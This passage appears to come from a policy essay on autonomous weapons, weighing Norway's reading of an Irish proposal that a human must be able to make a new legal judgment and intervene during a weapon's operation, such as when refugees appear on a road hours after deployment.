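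Norway's interpretation of Ireland's proposal would be a more useful minimum standard. Under it, someone must be able to make a new judgment and act on it whenever the law requires one. This is still imprecise, since it sets no number of minutes and doesn't specify how people stop the weapon. But it would require the second government to explain how anyone could respond if refugees appeared on the road in the third hour.
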